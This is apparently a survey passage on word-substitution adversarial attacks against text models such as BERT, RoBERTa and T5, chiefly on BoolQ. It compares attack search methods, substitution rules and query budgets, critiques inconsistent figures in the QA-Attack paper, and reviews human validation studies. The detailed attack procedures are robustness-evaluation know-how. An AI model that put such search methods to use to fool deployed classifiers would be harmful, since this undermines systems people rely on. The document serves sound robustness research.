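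The reason for the higher success rate is not known. The yes/no format may contribute, since the attacker has to push the model across only one boundary, and so may the two-part input, whose parts must match. Neither can be the whole explanation, because paraphrase detection has both features and the lowest success rate of the five.

Length is a more plausible explanation. The same 10% limit allows two replacements in a 20-word sentence but about ten in an average BoolQ input, and a longer text gives the attack more words to choose from. The model may also be less sure of its answers on BoolQ, so smaller changes can flip them. Or the answer may depend on one short phrase in the passage, whose meaning a single bad synonym can change. If that also changes the correct answer, the flip is not an error.

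Raman and colleagues' experiments do not separate these possibilities. A further test could allow the same number of replacements on every task and compare only examples on which the model was equally confident. That would at least show whether length and confidence are enough to explain the difference.

### Other evidence on the ranking

A broader comparison of model families includes BoolQ but measures something else. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters. The models included RoBERTa, several sizes of GPT-2, and T5 (which has one network to read the input and another to write the output), but not BERT.

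The BoolQ tests used two collections of slightly edited examples. One is a contrast set, where small edits change the correct answer. Among models with at least 85% accuracy on ordinary questions, the best scores were 78.1% and 79.3%, about 11 and 10 points below the same models' ordinary accuracy. RoBERTa-base scored 80.6% in the tests by Raman and colleagues, so it would not have met the 85% requirement.

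A contrast set tests whether a model changes its answer when it should. Word-substitution attacks don't test this, because they are meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. The always-"yes" model would fail every contrast example whose correct answer is "no". Gupta and colleagues' BoolQ results therefore neither confirm nor contradict the ranking from the attacks.

They ran TextFooler and four other attacks, but only on AG News and MultiNLI, with 100 examples from each. They counted a changed prediction as a success only if the correct label was unchanged, according to GPT-4, and a separate detector did not flag the text as an attack. These conditions reduced TextFooler's success rate against the largest GPT-2 on MultiNLI from 94.9% to 6%.

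That is an extreme case, because they had trained the detector on TextFooler's own output. Still, GPT-4 judged that the attacks had changed the correct label in 11 to 32% of the news examples, and in about 40% of the MultiNLI examples for three of the five attacks, though they estimate that 10 to 20% of its judgements were wrong. Raman and colleagues' ranking looks clearest on AG News, where some of the flips are therefore probably not mistakes by the models. The ranking would still hold if such cases were equally common for all three models, but nobody has checked this.

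The other comparison comes from misinformation detection. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) extended an attack that keeps several partly altered texts at each step, whereas TextFooler keeps only one. It takes replacement words from a masked language model and can also delete words. They tested it against BERT, RoBERTa and a BiLSTM, an older type of network, on five tasks, including propaganda and rumour detection. Unlike their BERT, their RoBERTa had already gone through adversarial training, so RoBERTa's advantages may come from that training.

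In the propaganda task, BERT-Attack flipped 70% of BERT's answers but only 32% of RoBERTa's. BeamAttack, the stronger attack, flipped 98% of BERT's answers and 97% of RoBERTa's. RoBERTa was still harder to break, since BeamAttack needed about 10,300 queries per example against it and 1,400 against BERT, with the same settings for both models.

Fazla and colleagues also counted how many words each successful attack changed. Among successes with one to three changes, attacks on BERT outnumber those on RoBERTa, while at four or more changes the order reverses. The reversal means that attacks on RoBERTa more often needed extensive changes to succeed, which is also how Fazla and colleagues interpret it. It does not show that RoBERTa is weaker under heavy editing, because the counts include only successful attacks. Suppose each model had 100 successful attacks against it, and 80 of those on BERT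 but only 60 of those on RoBERTa needed three changes or fewer. That would leave 20 attacks on BERT and 40 on RoBERTa with four or more changes, although the total is the same for both models.

Extensive changes are also more likely to ruin the text. Human judges found that 7% of the texts in a sample of BeamAttack's output kept their original meaning, 63% had changed meaning and 30% were nonsense. In one, "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" became "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". The sample came only from the fact-checking task and 96% of it targeted RoBERTa, so it does not show whether the texts that fooled BERT were any better. If they were, raw success rates understate the advantage of the more robust model, because the attack needs larger edits to fool it, and those more often change the correct answer.

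## How search effort and substitution rules change the result

Raman and colleagues found that TextFooler left RoBERTa-base with 28.2% accuracy on BoolQ. Ivgi and Berant ran TextFooler's search against RoBERTa-large on the same dataset, with the same limit of replacing 10% of the words, and got 67.7%. The larger model may explain part of this gap, but its clean accuracy is only 4 points higher. The two studies also used very different rules for acceptable replacements.

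### Stricter rules for replacements

Ivgi and Berant tightened the rules because TextFooler's own rules often let through replacements that changed the correct answer. Besides protecting the question and the content words that the passage shares with it, they allow about ten replacements in an average passage, a tenth of its words. Candidates come from the synonym dictionary of the genetic attack, which is smaller than TextFooler's, and each one has to pass three filters:

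- It must have the same part of speech as the original word, according to the language-processing library spaCy.
- It must not raise the perplexity of the surrounding text, in a window of size 101, by more than 25% according to GPT-2.
- The 15 words centred on the replacement must keep a similarity of at least 0.7 to the original 15, according to the Universal Sentence Encoder.

The filters test each replacement alone, in an otherwise unchanged passage, and the attack may then combine any replacements that passed. Because the filters run once, before any attack starts, this saves a lot of computing and gives every attack and model the same set of allowed texts. However, no filter checks the finished text, so two neighbouring synonyms may not go together even if each is fine alone.

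The estimate of $3.64 \times 10^{25}$ allowed texts per passage that Ivgi and Berant give is roughly $(1 + 3.6)^{38.7}$, so it appears to ignore the limit on replacements. With $n$ replaceable words, $k$ synonyms for each and at most $D$ replacements, the count is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{D} \binom{n}{j} k^j,$$

or about $2.6 \times 10^{14}$ for $n = 39$, $k = 3.6$ and $D = 10$. Even in this smaller space, a budget of 2,000 queries covers only about one text in 130 billion, so a lot depends on which texts the attack tries.

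### Best-first search

A greedy search never undoes a replacement, so under these rules a bad choice uses up one of the attack's ten replacements and prevents it from changing that word again. Ivgi and Berant illustrate this with a film review. One first replacement lowers the probability of the correct label to 0.60 and another lowers it to 0.65, but only the 0.65 text can lead to a flipped answer. A greedy search misses the flip because it continues from the text with the lower probability.

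Their own attack uses best-first search, which keeps the untried branches in a heap, a data structure that always hands back the entry with the lowest score. The score is the model's probability for the correct answer. The search runs as follows:

1. Put the original passage into the heap.
2. Take out the text with the lowest score.
3. To choose a position, try one randomly picked synonym for each replaceable word, run the model on each result, and put all of them into the heap as provisional texts.
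4. To choose a word, take the provisional text with the lowest score, run the model on every synonym for that position, and put these texts into the heap too.
5. Go back to step 2 until the answer flips, the heap is empty or the budget runs out.

In the film review, the search also starts with the 0.60 text. But if every text generated from it scores above 0.65, the 0.65 text has the lowest score in the heap, so the search continues from there. Going back requires no extra queries because the score is already in the heap.

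Choosing the position before the replacement word takes far fewer queries per step. A search that tries every synonym at every position needs about $39 \times 3.6 \approx 140$ queries for its first replacement, while one that chooses the position first needs about $39 + 3.6 \approx 43$. Ten successive replacements, with one word fewer to consider each time, take about 1,240 queries with the joint search and 380 with the two-step search. A limit of 2,000 queries therefore allows one complete path with the joint search and about five with the two-step search.

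Testing a position with a single random synonym saves effort but gives only a rough estimate of the position's usefulness. If one of a word's four synonyms would flip the answer and the other three would do nothing, the position will look useless three times out of four. The heap partly compensates by keeping low-scoring positions available for later.

Ivgi and Berant tested both ideas by removing them. When the search could not go back, the attack succeeded less often, especially on BoolQ. A greedy search without the split did poorly because it used up its budget too quickly.

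Best-first search uses the model's probabilities to rank candidate texts. If an attacker sees only "yes" or "no", the search cannot rank texts that have not flipped the answer. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of greedy search in label-only attacks. Their method replaces random words until the answer flips, then keeps swapping synonyms at the changed positions to bring the text closer to the original. It can revisit any of those positions, but favours those where changes have flipped the answer most often so far. *PivotAttack* (2026), another label-only method with a limited budget, starts by finding the words that keep the model's answer from changing.

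### Four searches against the same model

Ivgi and Berant attacked 1,000 questions from BoolQ's development set, using the same rules and a budget of 2,000 queries for each attack. Their RoBERTa-large model had no special training against attacks and scored 84.5% on unaltered questions. The success rates in the table are calculated from that score.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
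| TextFooler | 67.7% | 20% |
| Random sampling | 62.1% | 27% |
| Genetic attack | 52.0% | 38% |
| Best-first search | 50.2% | 41% |
| Best-first search and TextFooler combined | 50.0% | 41% |

Every row uses the same model and substitution rules, so the 17.5-point gap between TextFooler and best-first search comes from the search alone. A model that always answers "yes" would keep about 62% accuracy. RoBERTa-large looks better than that under TextFooler but clearly worse under best-first search.

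Adding TextFooler to best-first search lowered robust accuracy on BoolQ by only 0.2 points, or about two questions in 1,000. The drop was much larger when Ivgi and Berant attacked BERT-base on IMDB, a dataset of long film reviews, where robust accuracy was 49.9% under best-first search and 41.2% under the two attacks combined. Even the strongest single search had therefore missed many adversarial examples on IMDB, and a third attack could find more on BoolQ too.

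Surprisingly, TextFooler does worse than random sampling, which draws up to 2,000 texts from the attack space and keeps the one with the lowest probability for the correct answer. The likely reason is that TextFooler stops early. Ivgi and Berant describe this type of search as testing each replacement on its own in the original passage, sorting the words by the result, and then working through that list. The tests take about 140 queries, and working through the list takes at most ten more. If the answer has not flipped by then, the attack ends with over 1,800 queries unused. In their plot of success against query budget, TextFooler starts well and then levels off.

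A plan made this way also misses replacements that work only together. Suppose that "regularly" and "entire" both support a "yes" in the museum passage. Replacing either one may barely lower the probability of "yes" because the other still supports it, so TextFooler would rank both words low, even though replacing both flips the answer. A random draw often changes many words at once, so it can replace both by chance.

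Random sampling also beat TextFooler against all six BoolQ models that Ivgi and Berant trained to resist attacks, so the result does not depend on one unusual model. It does seem to depend on the task, because TextFooler was the stronger attack on IMDB, where it reduced the undefended model's accuracy to 70.2%, compared with 73.1% for random sampling. Two explanations are possible, though nobody has tested either. The effects of single words may add up more simply in a film review, which would suit TextFooler's fixed plan, or the attack space for long reviews, some $10^{64}$ texts, may be too large for random sampling to work well.

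With budgets above 2,000 queries, best-first search and the genetic attack kept finding new adversarial examples, though more and more slowly, while TextFooler and random sampling did not. The attacks' ranking stayed the same, and Ivgi and Berant conclude that 2,000 queries are enough for comparing attacks and defences. That seems fair, but 50.0% still overestimates RoBERTa-large's absolute robustness by an unknown amount.

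### Rules can matter more than search

Ivgi and Berant also ran best-first search and TextFooler under TextFooler's original rules, with the larger dictionary, looser filters, and no limit on replacements or queries. Both attacks succeeded close to 100% of the time, though the paper gives no separate figure for BoolQ. Because the dictionary, filters, replacement limit, and query limit all changed at once, it isn't possible to tell how much each change contributed.

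If looser substitution rules allow every text that stricter rules allow, true robust accuracy cannot be higher under the looser rules, because every adversarial example under the stricter rules remains one. Ivgi and Berant describe their attack space as a strict subset of earlier ones. If that is right, the 50.0% robust accuracy they report for RoBERTa-large is also an upper bound under the earlier, looser rules.

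The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from sentiment and sentence-pair tasks. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) tested each of several search methods under three sets of substitution rules. One set took replacement words from counter-fitted vectors, one from WordNet, and one from HowNet, a database that describes words by their basic units of meaning. All three required the same part of speech and a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original text, though they did not all measure similarity the same way. The table gives success rates against BERT on Yelp reviews with no limit on queries, and shows the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

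| Search | Counter-fitted vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% (61) | 53.9% (118) | 72.3% (279) |
| Rank by deletion, then greedy | 33.7% (189) | 54.3% (238) | 91.9% (364) |
| Greedy over all positions | 39.5% (810) | 63.2% (1,480) | 93.2% (3,668) |
| Beam search, eight texts kept | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

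Particle swarm search keeps a population of texts and mixes each one with the best found so far. With substitutes from counter-fitted vectors, it flipped 47.2% of the answers and used over 20,000 queries per success. Replacing words in random order with candidates from HowNet flipped 72.3% and used fewer than 300 queries per success. On these reviews, the choice of word source and filter made more difference than a hundredfold increase in search effort.

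How much the search method matters depends on the substitution rules. On short film reviews with counter-fitted vectors, all the searches Yoo and colleagues tried had success rates between 17.0% and 21.8%, probably because the rules allowed so few texts that even a crude search tried most of the useful ones. With HowNet on the same reviews, the rates ranged from 48.8% to 82.4%. BoolQ passages are long, so even strict rules leave many texts to search, which is consistent with the wide spread in Ivgi and Berant's results.

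The query budget can also change which attack looks strongest. When Yoo and colleagues limited the number of queries, searches that rank words before replacing them did best on both kinds of review at small budgets, while greedy and beam search did better at larger ones. At the smallest budgets, even a random order beat ranking by deletion, because ranking uses up queries. Yoo and colleagues criticise earlier papers for changing the rules along with the search, including the original TextFooler paper, which compared TextFooler with the genetic attack although the two used different filters.

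Yoo and colleagues judged the altered texts only by automatic scores. Some of HowNet's high success may therefore come from looser rules allowing replacements that changed the correct label, rather than from exposing more model errors.

A robust accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without the attack's substitution rules and query budget. Ivgi and Berant's 50.0% is the share of questions that RoBERTa-large answered correctly and for which two particular searches, with 2,000 queries each, failed to flip the answer by replacing up to a tenth of the passage's words from a filtered dictionary. With TextFooler alone the figure would have been 67.7%, and with looser rules it would probably have been far below 50%. The 28.2% for RoBERTa-base and the 67.7% for RoBERTa-large are thus weak evidence of which model is more robust. Comparing them would require attacking both under the same rules,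 preferably with a search that does not stop after 150 queries.

### Cheaper word selection for long texts

An attack with a fixed query budget can try more substitutions if it uses fewer queries to find the important words. Ranking words by deletion uses about 98 queries on an average BoolQ passage. *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (Ghosh and Rusert, 2025) proposes a kind of binary search instead. The search removes each half of the text in turn, keeps the half whose removal hurts the model's prediction more, and repeats until one word is left. On Yelp reviews, this used 32% fewer queries but made the attack 5 points less effective.

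Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, tried to reduce the number of queries without making the attack less successful. Hybrid Select repeatedly splits the text into two, three or six parts until the chosen part is at most 10% of the original length, then tests the words in that part one by one. A sentence-level version begins by removing whole sentences. Dynamic Select chooses the number of parts based on the text's length, using whichever number needed the fewest queries on a separate set of examples.

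For a 98-word passage split into thirds, Hybrid Select would need about 13 queries to find its first word. The total reduction in queries is smaller, because ranking by deletion orders all the words at once, while Hybrid Select needs more queries for each further word. Against DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on IMDB reviews, a successful attack took an average of 425 queries with the usual ranking and 362 with the sentence-level version, or 15% fewer. Both had success rates of 98 to 99%. The paper illustrates its headline reduction of about 26% with a comparison to BinarySelect, which took 484 queries.

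Results for other models and methods were mixed. Against GPT-2, Hybrid Select with three parts used 20% fewer queries than the usual ranking on IMDB but slightly more on Yelp. Dynamic Select alone took 456 queries against DistilBERT on IMDB, more than the usual ranking. Combining it with Hybrid Select reduced this to 395, but the same combination succeeded against GPT-2 only 69% of the time, compared with 90% for the usual ranking.

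Belde and colleagues tested three sentiment datasets (IMDB, Yelp and Rotten Tomatoes) and AG News, but no question answering, and they did not ask people to check the altered texts. Sentence-level selection might suit BoolQ, where the answer often depends on one or two sentences of the passage. BoolQ's 10% limit on replacements is a bigger obstacle, because the main tests had no limit and the methods that used fewer queries often changed more words than the usual ranking did. A separate test on IMDB compared the usual ranking with repeatedly splitting the text into thirds until single words remained. With no limit on replacements, the usual ranking succeeded 99% of the time and splitting 98%. When the attack could change only 15 words, about 7% of an average review, the rates fell to 56% and 41%. Under BoolQ's limit, an attack that saves queries by choosing words less carefully could therefore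 make a model look more robust than it is.

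## An attack designed for question answering

Unlike the attacks described so far, QA-Attack uses the question to decide which passage words matter. Li, Ni and colleagues introduced it in *Deceiving question-answering models*, a 2024 preprint that was published in the journal *Neural Networks* in September 2025. They report that it lowers BERT-base's scores on BoolQ more than six rival attacks do. But the results are weak evidence of how robust BERT is, because several of the published figures contradict each other and the researchers did not ask people whether the altered passages still supported the correct answers.

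### How QA-Attack chooses and replaces words

QA-Attack changes only the passage. It gives each passage word an attention score and a deletion score, adds the two, and replaces the words with the highest totals.

The attention score comes from UnifiedQA, a separate model based on T5 and trained for question answering. As UnifiedQA processes the question and passage, its attention weights determine how much each token draws on every other token. QA-Attack averages these weights over all layers and attention heads (the parallel copies of the attention mechanism in each layer), then assigns the averages to the passage words.

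The deletion score comes from the model under attack. Let $q$ be the question, $C$ the passage, $a$ the answer and $C \setminus c_i$ the passage without its word $c_i$. The score is

$$I_i = \log P(a \mid q, C) - \log P(a \mid q, C \setminus c_i),$$

which is TextFooler's deletion test with log-probabilities. If $A_i$ is the word's attention score, the total is

$$s_i = \mathrm{norm}(A_i) + \mathrm{norm}(I_i),$$

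where "norm" puts both kinds of score on a common scale. The article does not say which scaling it uses.

In the invented museum example, deleting "entire" lowered the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.55, and deleting "welcomes" lowered it to 0.70. Suppose that deleting "museum" lowers it to 0.80, and that each score is divided by the largest of its kind. With made-up attention scores, the ranking could look like this:

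| Word | Deletion | Attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| entire | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| museum | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| welcomes | 0.51 | 0.60 | 1.11 |

"Museum" moves ahead of "welcomes" because it gets a lot of attention, which is plausible for a word that also appears in the question. QA-Attack has no rule like Ivgi and Berant's to protect such shared words.

In the standard setting, the attack selects the five words with the highest totals ($top_k = 5$). It masks each one and takes two of BERT's most probable predictions for the gap ($d = 2$). Of the altered passages that flip the answer, it keeps the one that changes the model's output scores most. BAE finds candidates the same way, but Li, Ni and colleagues describe no filters like BAE's.

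On BoolQ, the combined ranking lowered F1 more than ranking by attention or deletion alone, whether the attack selected three, five, seven or ten words. On SQuAD 1.1, where answers are phrases from the passage, giving more weight to the deletion score weakened the attack much more than giving more weight to the attention score, so attention seems to be the more useful signal there.

Attention may be especially useful when the attacked model is T5. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Generative Models* (Li, 2025), the first author's doctoral thesis, labels the attacked T5 as UnifiedQA in the BoolQ results, and UnifiedQA is also the source of the attention scores. When the target is BERT, the scores come from a different model, so the attack works only to the extent that both models rely on the same words.

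### Reported results on BoolQ

Li, Ni and colleagues attacked T5, BERT-base and LongT5, a version of T5 for long inputs. Before the attacks, F1 scores on BoolQ were 85.2 for T5, 80.4 for BERT-base and 86.1 for LongT5. The table gives the scores under attack as F1 / exact match, where exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer.

| Attack | T5 | BERT-base | LongT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
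| Trick Me If You Can | 17.43 / 19.36 | 21.35 / 13.28 | 29.77 / 9.82 |
| RobustQA | 14.33 / 18.92 | 24.81 / 9.21 | 24.56 / 8.21 |
| TextFooler | 20.11 / 19.07 | 33.02 / 11.57 | 33.02 / 11.57 |
| T3 | 15.16 / 14.74 | 22.06 / 11.02 | 22.06 / 11.02 |
| PIA | 11.23 / 15.11 | 20.13 / 8.93 | 20.23 / 7.44 |
| LLM-Attack | 11.91 / 15.77 | 21.11 / 9.52 | 21.11 / 8.32 |
| QA-Attack | 8.64 / 13.90 | 18.39 / 6.51 | 17.67 / 7.03 |

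Models score lowest under QA-Attack in every column. On BERT-base, QA-Attack reduces F1 from 80.4 to 18.39, a relative loss of 77%, which is 18 points more than TextFooler's 59%. The article gives no exact match score for the unattacked model. If that score was also 80.4, QA-Attack flipped 92% of the correct answers and TextFooler flipped 86%, a gap of 6 points.

An exact match of 6.51 would be extraordinary for such a small search. With five positions, each keeping its original word or taking one of two candidates, only 242 altered passages are possible. Under Ivgi and Berant's rules, best-first search with up to ten replacements and 2,000 queries still left RoBERTa-large with 50.2% accuracy. The models and the rules both differ, and unfiltered BERT predictions can change a passage's meaning far more than entries from a filtered synonym dictionary.

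Li, Ni and colleagues mention GPT variants as common choices for yes/no questions, but they did not attack any GPT model. They used GPT-2 only to measure how fluent the altered texts were.

RoBERTa appears only in a transfer test, which checks whether passages altered to fool one model also fool others. Li, Ni and colleagues tested passages made against T5 on RoBERTa, and passages made against RoBERTa on T5. They also tested both sets on DistilBERT and MultiQA, another question-answering model. They report that QA-Attack's passages lowered the other models' F1 more than passages from TASA, TextFooler and T3 did. The paper gives these scores only in a chart, and it has no table of direct attacks on RoBERTa to compare with the other studies.

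They interpret the transfer as a sign that the models share weaknesses. That is possible, but a replacement that changes the correct answer would also transfer. If an altered passage now supports "no", every model that reads it well should answer "no", and the test would count each of those answers as a failure.

On SQuAD 1.1, they also attacked four sizes of BERT and concluded that larger models are more robust. Exact match under attack rose from 11.82 for the smallest to 14.25 for the largest. They do not give the four models' scores before the attack, so the largest may have scored higher to begin with. The three scores for the 8-layer BERT-medium are also identical to those they report elsewhere in the article for the 12-layer BERT-base.

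### Two defences, tested on T5

Li, Ni and colleagues ran the attacks against T5 with two defences. Frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS) replaces rare words with common synonyms. Attacks often introduce rare words, so this may undo some of their changes. RanMASK masks random words during fine-tuning so the model learns to answer from incomplete text.

On BoolQ, T5's exact match under QA-Attack was 13.90 without a defence, 38.34 with FGWS and 40.51 with RanMASK. Both defences helped considerably, but the defended model still did much worse than one that always answers "yes". The article does not give the defended models' scores on unaltered questions, so the defences' effect on accuracy there is unknown. It describes FGWS as a training method in one place and as a detector of altered texts in another, and does not explain how a detected text counts towards exact match.

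QA-Attack again has the lowest scores of all the attacks tested, by about 0.6 points under each defence. The next lowest scores for T5 were 38.97 under FGWS, from Trick Me If You Can, and 41.12 under RanMASK, from PIA. The 0.6-point lead is smaller than the standard error of each score, which would be about 0.9 points even if the test used all 3,270 development questions. The defence results also include scores of 45.71 and 41.63 for TASA on BoolQ, although the main results list TASA as not applicable to yes/no questions.

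### Figures that contradict each other

If F1 measures word overlap, it should equal exact match on BoolQ. This kind of F1 combines precision, the share of words in the model's answer that are also in the reference answer, with recall, the share of words in the reference answer that are also in the model's answer. For a one-word answer, both are 1 if the words match and 0 if they don't. Even for longer answers, exact match can't be higher than this kind of F1, because an answer that matches exactly has an F1 of 1. Yet on BERT-base, QA-Attack's F1 is almost three times its exact match, and on T5, exact match is higher than F1 for five of the seven attacks.

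F1 can also measure how well a classifier identifies one class, such as the questions whose answer is "yes". If the model answers a share $A$ of all questions correctly, this kind of F1 can be at most

$$\frac{2A}{1 + A},$$

which it reaches when all the correct answers belong to that class. For an exact match of 6.51%, the limit is 12.2%, well below the reported 18.39. Six of the seven BERT-base results exceed their limits. Neither definition fits the whole table, so it is unclear which column, if either, is robust accuracy in the sense used by the other studies. Raman and colleagues' 21.8% for BERT-base under TextFooler lies between the 11.57 and the 33.02 reported here, so it doesn't settle the matter.

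BERT-base and LongT5 have identical results under TextFooler, and also under T3. Three further scores, for text similarity, also match, all to two decimal places. In Li's thesis, dated May 2025, the two models' results under QA-Attack are identical too. The journal article has new figures for QA-Attack on LongT5 but keeps the matching ones for TextFooler and T3. Two different models are very unlikely to produce the same five scores under the same attack, so at least some of these figures are unreliable.

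Another conflict in the reported scores affects QA-Attack's lead on T5. When Li, Ni and colleagues varied the number of candidates per word, F1 on BoolQ was 19.22 with one candidate, 15.16 with two and 11.43 with three. The main results also use two candidates but report 8.64. For the other four datasets in this test, the two-candidate scores match the main T5 results. If 15.16 is correct for BoolQ, PIA, LLM-Attack and RobustQA are all stronger than QA-Attack on T5. T3's F1 in the main table is also 15.16.

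The comparison of word sources has a similar problem. It lists BERT-base's exact match as 18.39 when the substitutes come from BERT's predictions, 19.35 when they come from WordNet and 26.91 when they come from HowNet. But in the main results, 18.39 is the F1 and exact match is 6.51. All six scores for BERT's predictions in this comparison, across two models and three datasets, appear elsewhere in the article as F1. Predicted words lower BERT-base's score only about one point more than dictionary synonyms do if the WordNet score is also F1, but almost 13 points more if it is exact match. This matters because a synonym dictionary is less likely to supply words with a different meaning.

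It is also unclear how many words the attack changes. In the printed algorithm, each altered passage is the original with one of the five selected words replaced. According to the text, however, the attack typically changes five words, and both examples in the thesis contain five replacements. In an average BoolQ passage of 98 words, one replacement leaves 99% of the words unchanged and five leave 95%, but the reported ROUGE score, a measure of overlap with the original text, is only 77.21 for the attack on BERT-base.

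The printed algorithm also differs from the text in how it scores words. It takes the union of the attention and deletion scores instead of their sum. It also uses the absolute change after a deletion, so a word whose removal makes the correct answer more probable would rank as highly as one whose removal makes it less probable by the same amount.

The comparison with TextFooler also depends on whether the attacked model saw the question during TextFooler's search, which is unclear. Li, Ni and colleagues write that they adapted TextFooler to process only the passage and removed the questions. If this means only that TextFooler could not edit the question, both attacks worked under the same restriction. If the model did not see the question either, TextFooler had to rank words without any information about the question.

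Shared software makes such comparisons easier to check. *RobustQA* (2023) presents an open-source toolkit that adapts attacks on text classifiers to question answering and supports six attack algorithms. The results table lists a different RobustQA, which Li, Ni and colleagues attribute to a 2018 paper.

Even with consistent figures, a paper that proposes an attack gives limited evidence about the models it attacks. It can show that particular altered passages flip a model's answer and that the new attack finds more of them than older ones under the same rules, but measuring how often the model misreads passages also requires checking that the correct answers stayed the same. Researchers proposing an attack also have a reason to look for the lowest model score, and loosening the replacement rules is an easy way to get one. QA-Attack's results therefore provide little evidence about whether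 BERT is more or less robust than T5, and no basis for ranking either model against RoBERTa or GPT-2.

### Probable words instead of synonyms

As with BAE, the word BERT predicts for a masked position may not be a synonym of the original, and QA-Attack has no filter to remove words that aren't. For example, BERT could predict "working" in place of "entire" in "throughout the entire week". The new word fits the sentence but changes the correct answer from "yes" to "no".

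The thesis gives a more harmless example from BoolQ. The question is whether the film *The Strangers* was based on a true story, and the passage says that the director "was inspired by real-life events". QA-Attack changes this to "influenced by real-life incidents" and makes three other replacements, after which the model answers "no". One of those three moves a series of break-ins from the director's neighbourhood to his home, which is false but has little to do with the question. Most readers would probably still answer "yes", so this looks like a real error by the model.

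The other example asks who ruled the Duchy of Normandy. The attack replaces "Richard I of Normandy" with "William I of Normandy", and the model's answer changes from "The French crown" to "William I of Normandy". The new answer follows from the altered passage. The original answer was doubtful, since the passage mentions the French crown only as the other party to a treaty.

The kinds of words QA-Attack replaces make such changes more likely on yes/no questions. On BoolQ, nouns make up only 10% of its replacements, compared with 41% for TextFooler. Adverbs make up 18%, compared with 7% for TextFooler, and pronouns, prepositions, conjunctions and other words make up 28%, compared with 10%. Li, Ni and colleagues argue that changing these function words disrupts a sentence's structure without noticeably changing its meaning, but a yes/no answer can depend on the difference between "before" and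 "after" or "with" and "without". TextFooler avoids many of these cases by skipping stop words.

Their explanation for the adjectives and adverbs is more worrying. They write that these words often decide a yes/no question and that "small changes can easily flip the correct answer", such as changing "always" to "sometimes" or "likely" to "unlikely". Neither change preserves the label if the question depends on that word.

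Li, Ni and colleagues did not run a human evaluation. They explain that they were not trying to make changes imperceptible to people, because attacks on question answering have different uses from attacks on tasks such as summarisation. They also say that earlier studies evaluated attacks without human judges, but one of the studies they cite, the TextBugger paper, did test its altered texts on human readers. Their explanation also doesn't address whether the changes alter the correct answer. Replacing "likely" with "unlikely" would alter it, even though a reader could easily miss the change.

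## Whether people still give the same answer

When a model changes its answer after a word substitution, the new answer is an error only if the altered passage still supports the original one. The filters inside an attack cannot guarantee this. Another language model can judge the altered passages, as GPT-4 did for Gupta and colleagues, but it may misread the same texts. The most direct check is to give the altered passages to people and measure how often they still choose the original answer. Ivgi and Berant did this for BoolQ, and so did Raman and colleagues, but the QA-Attack researchers did not.

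### What an invalid flip looks like

Ivgi and Berant print three BoolQ passages that an attack altered under TextFooler's original rules. In one, the attack replaced "prime" with "incipient", which removed the passage's statement about prime factors, and changed "neither prime nor composite" to "neither fiirst [sic] nor composite". Someone who remembers school arithmetic could still answer the question correctly, so a study of whether people still give the same answer has to tell them to use only the passage.

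The second question is whether there is a GMC version of the Chevrolet Avalanche, a pickup truck. The original passage says the truck "was not available as a GMC, but only as a Chevrolet", so the answer is "no". The attack replaced "available" with "affordable". A truck that was "not affordable as a GMC" was presumably sold as one at too high a price, so the altered passage supports "yes", and a model that switches to "yes" is correct for that passage. Preventing the attack from replacing words that also appear in the question would not have helped, because "available" is not one of them.

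The question in the third example is whether the old Panama Canal is still in use. The attack changed 12 words, so the original locks are now "over 100 centuries old" and "hoped to continue workplace indefinitely". The grammar is bad and the age is wrong by a factor of 100, but most readers would probably still answer "yes". A replacement can change the meaning of a passage without changing the correct answer.

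### People and models on attacked texts

Ivgi and Berant picked these examples to show what can go wrong, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often it does. To check their own, stricter rules, they ran a user study with 25 graduate students in natural language processing. The study covered 100 examples from BoolQ, 100 short film reviews from SST-2 and 50 long ones from IMDB. Each example had three versions: the original, a random text from its attack space, and a text from a best-first attack. Two students labelled each version, and no student saw more than one version of the same example.

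The table compares their accuracy with that of the attacked models, which were RoBERTa-large on BoolQ and BERT-base on the film reviews. All values are percentages.

| Task | People, original | People, random | People, best-first | Model, original | Model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 91.5 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 50.0 |
| IMDB | 98.0 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 93.4 | 41.2 |
| SST-2 | 97.0 | 96.0 | 94.4 | 91.9 | 80.5 |

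On BoolQ, two students each judged 100 examples per version, so the 5.5-point drop in accuracy from the original to the best-first texts amounts to 11 of 200 judgements. Accuracy on the random texts was 2.5 points higher than on the originals, which Ivgi and Berant attribute to noise in the dataset. The drop is not clearly larger than noise either, since the 95% range runs from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 12 if the judgements are treated as independent.

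People did worse on texts found by best-first search than on random texts in all three tasks, although both kinds came from the same attack space. This is probably because the search looks for texts that flip the model's answer, and changing a text's meaning is an easy way to do that. Even if only one text in 50 changes the correct answer, a search that tries up to 2,000 texts may well end on such a text. Human checks therefore need to cover the texts that the attack found, not just a random sample of the attack space.

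### Why one drop cannot be subtracted from the other

RoBERTa-large lost 34.5 points on BoolQ and people lost 5.5. The two drops measure different things, so the 29-point difference can't be taken as the model's real errors.

The model's accuracy is a worst-case figure, because a question counts as wrong if any of the texts the attacks tried flipped the model's answer. The students saw only one text per question, which the attack had chosen to mislead RoBERTa. Searching for wordings that mislead each student would presumably have lowered human accuracy too, so the comparison favors people.

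The drop in human accuracy also understates the share of invalid texts. Suppose that a share $v$ of the altered passages now supports the opposite answer, and that people read altered passages as well as original ones. On those passages, only the 11% who would normally disagree with the label still match it, so

$$0.89(1 - v) + 0.11v = 0.835,$$

which gives $v \approx 7\%$. If the invalid passages support neither answer and people guess, 0.5 takes the place of 0.11 and $v$ is about 14%.

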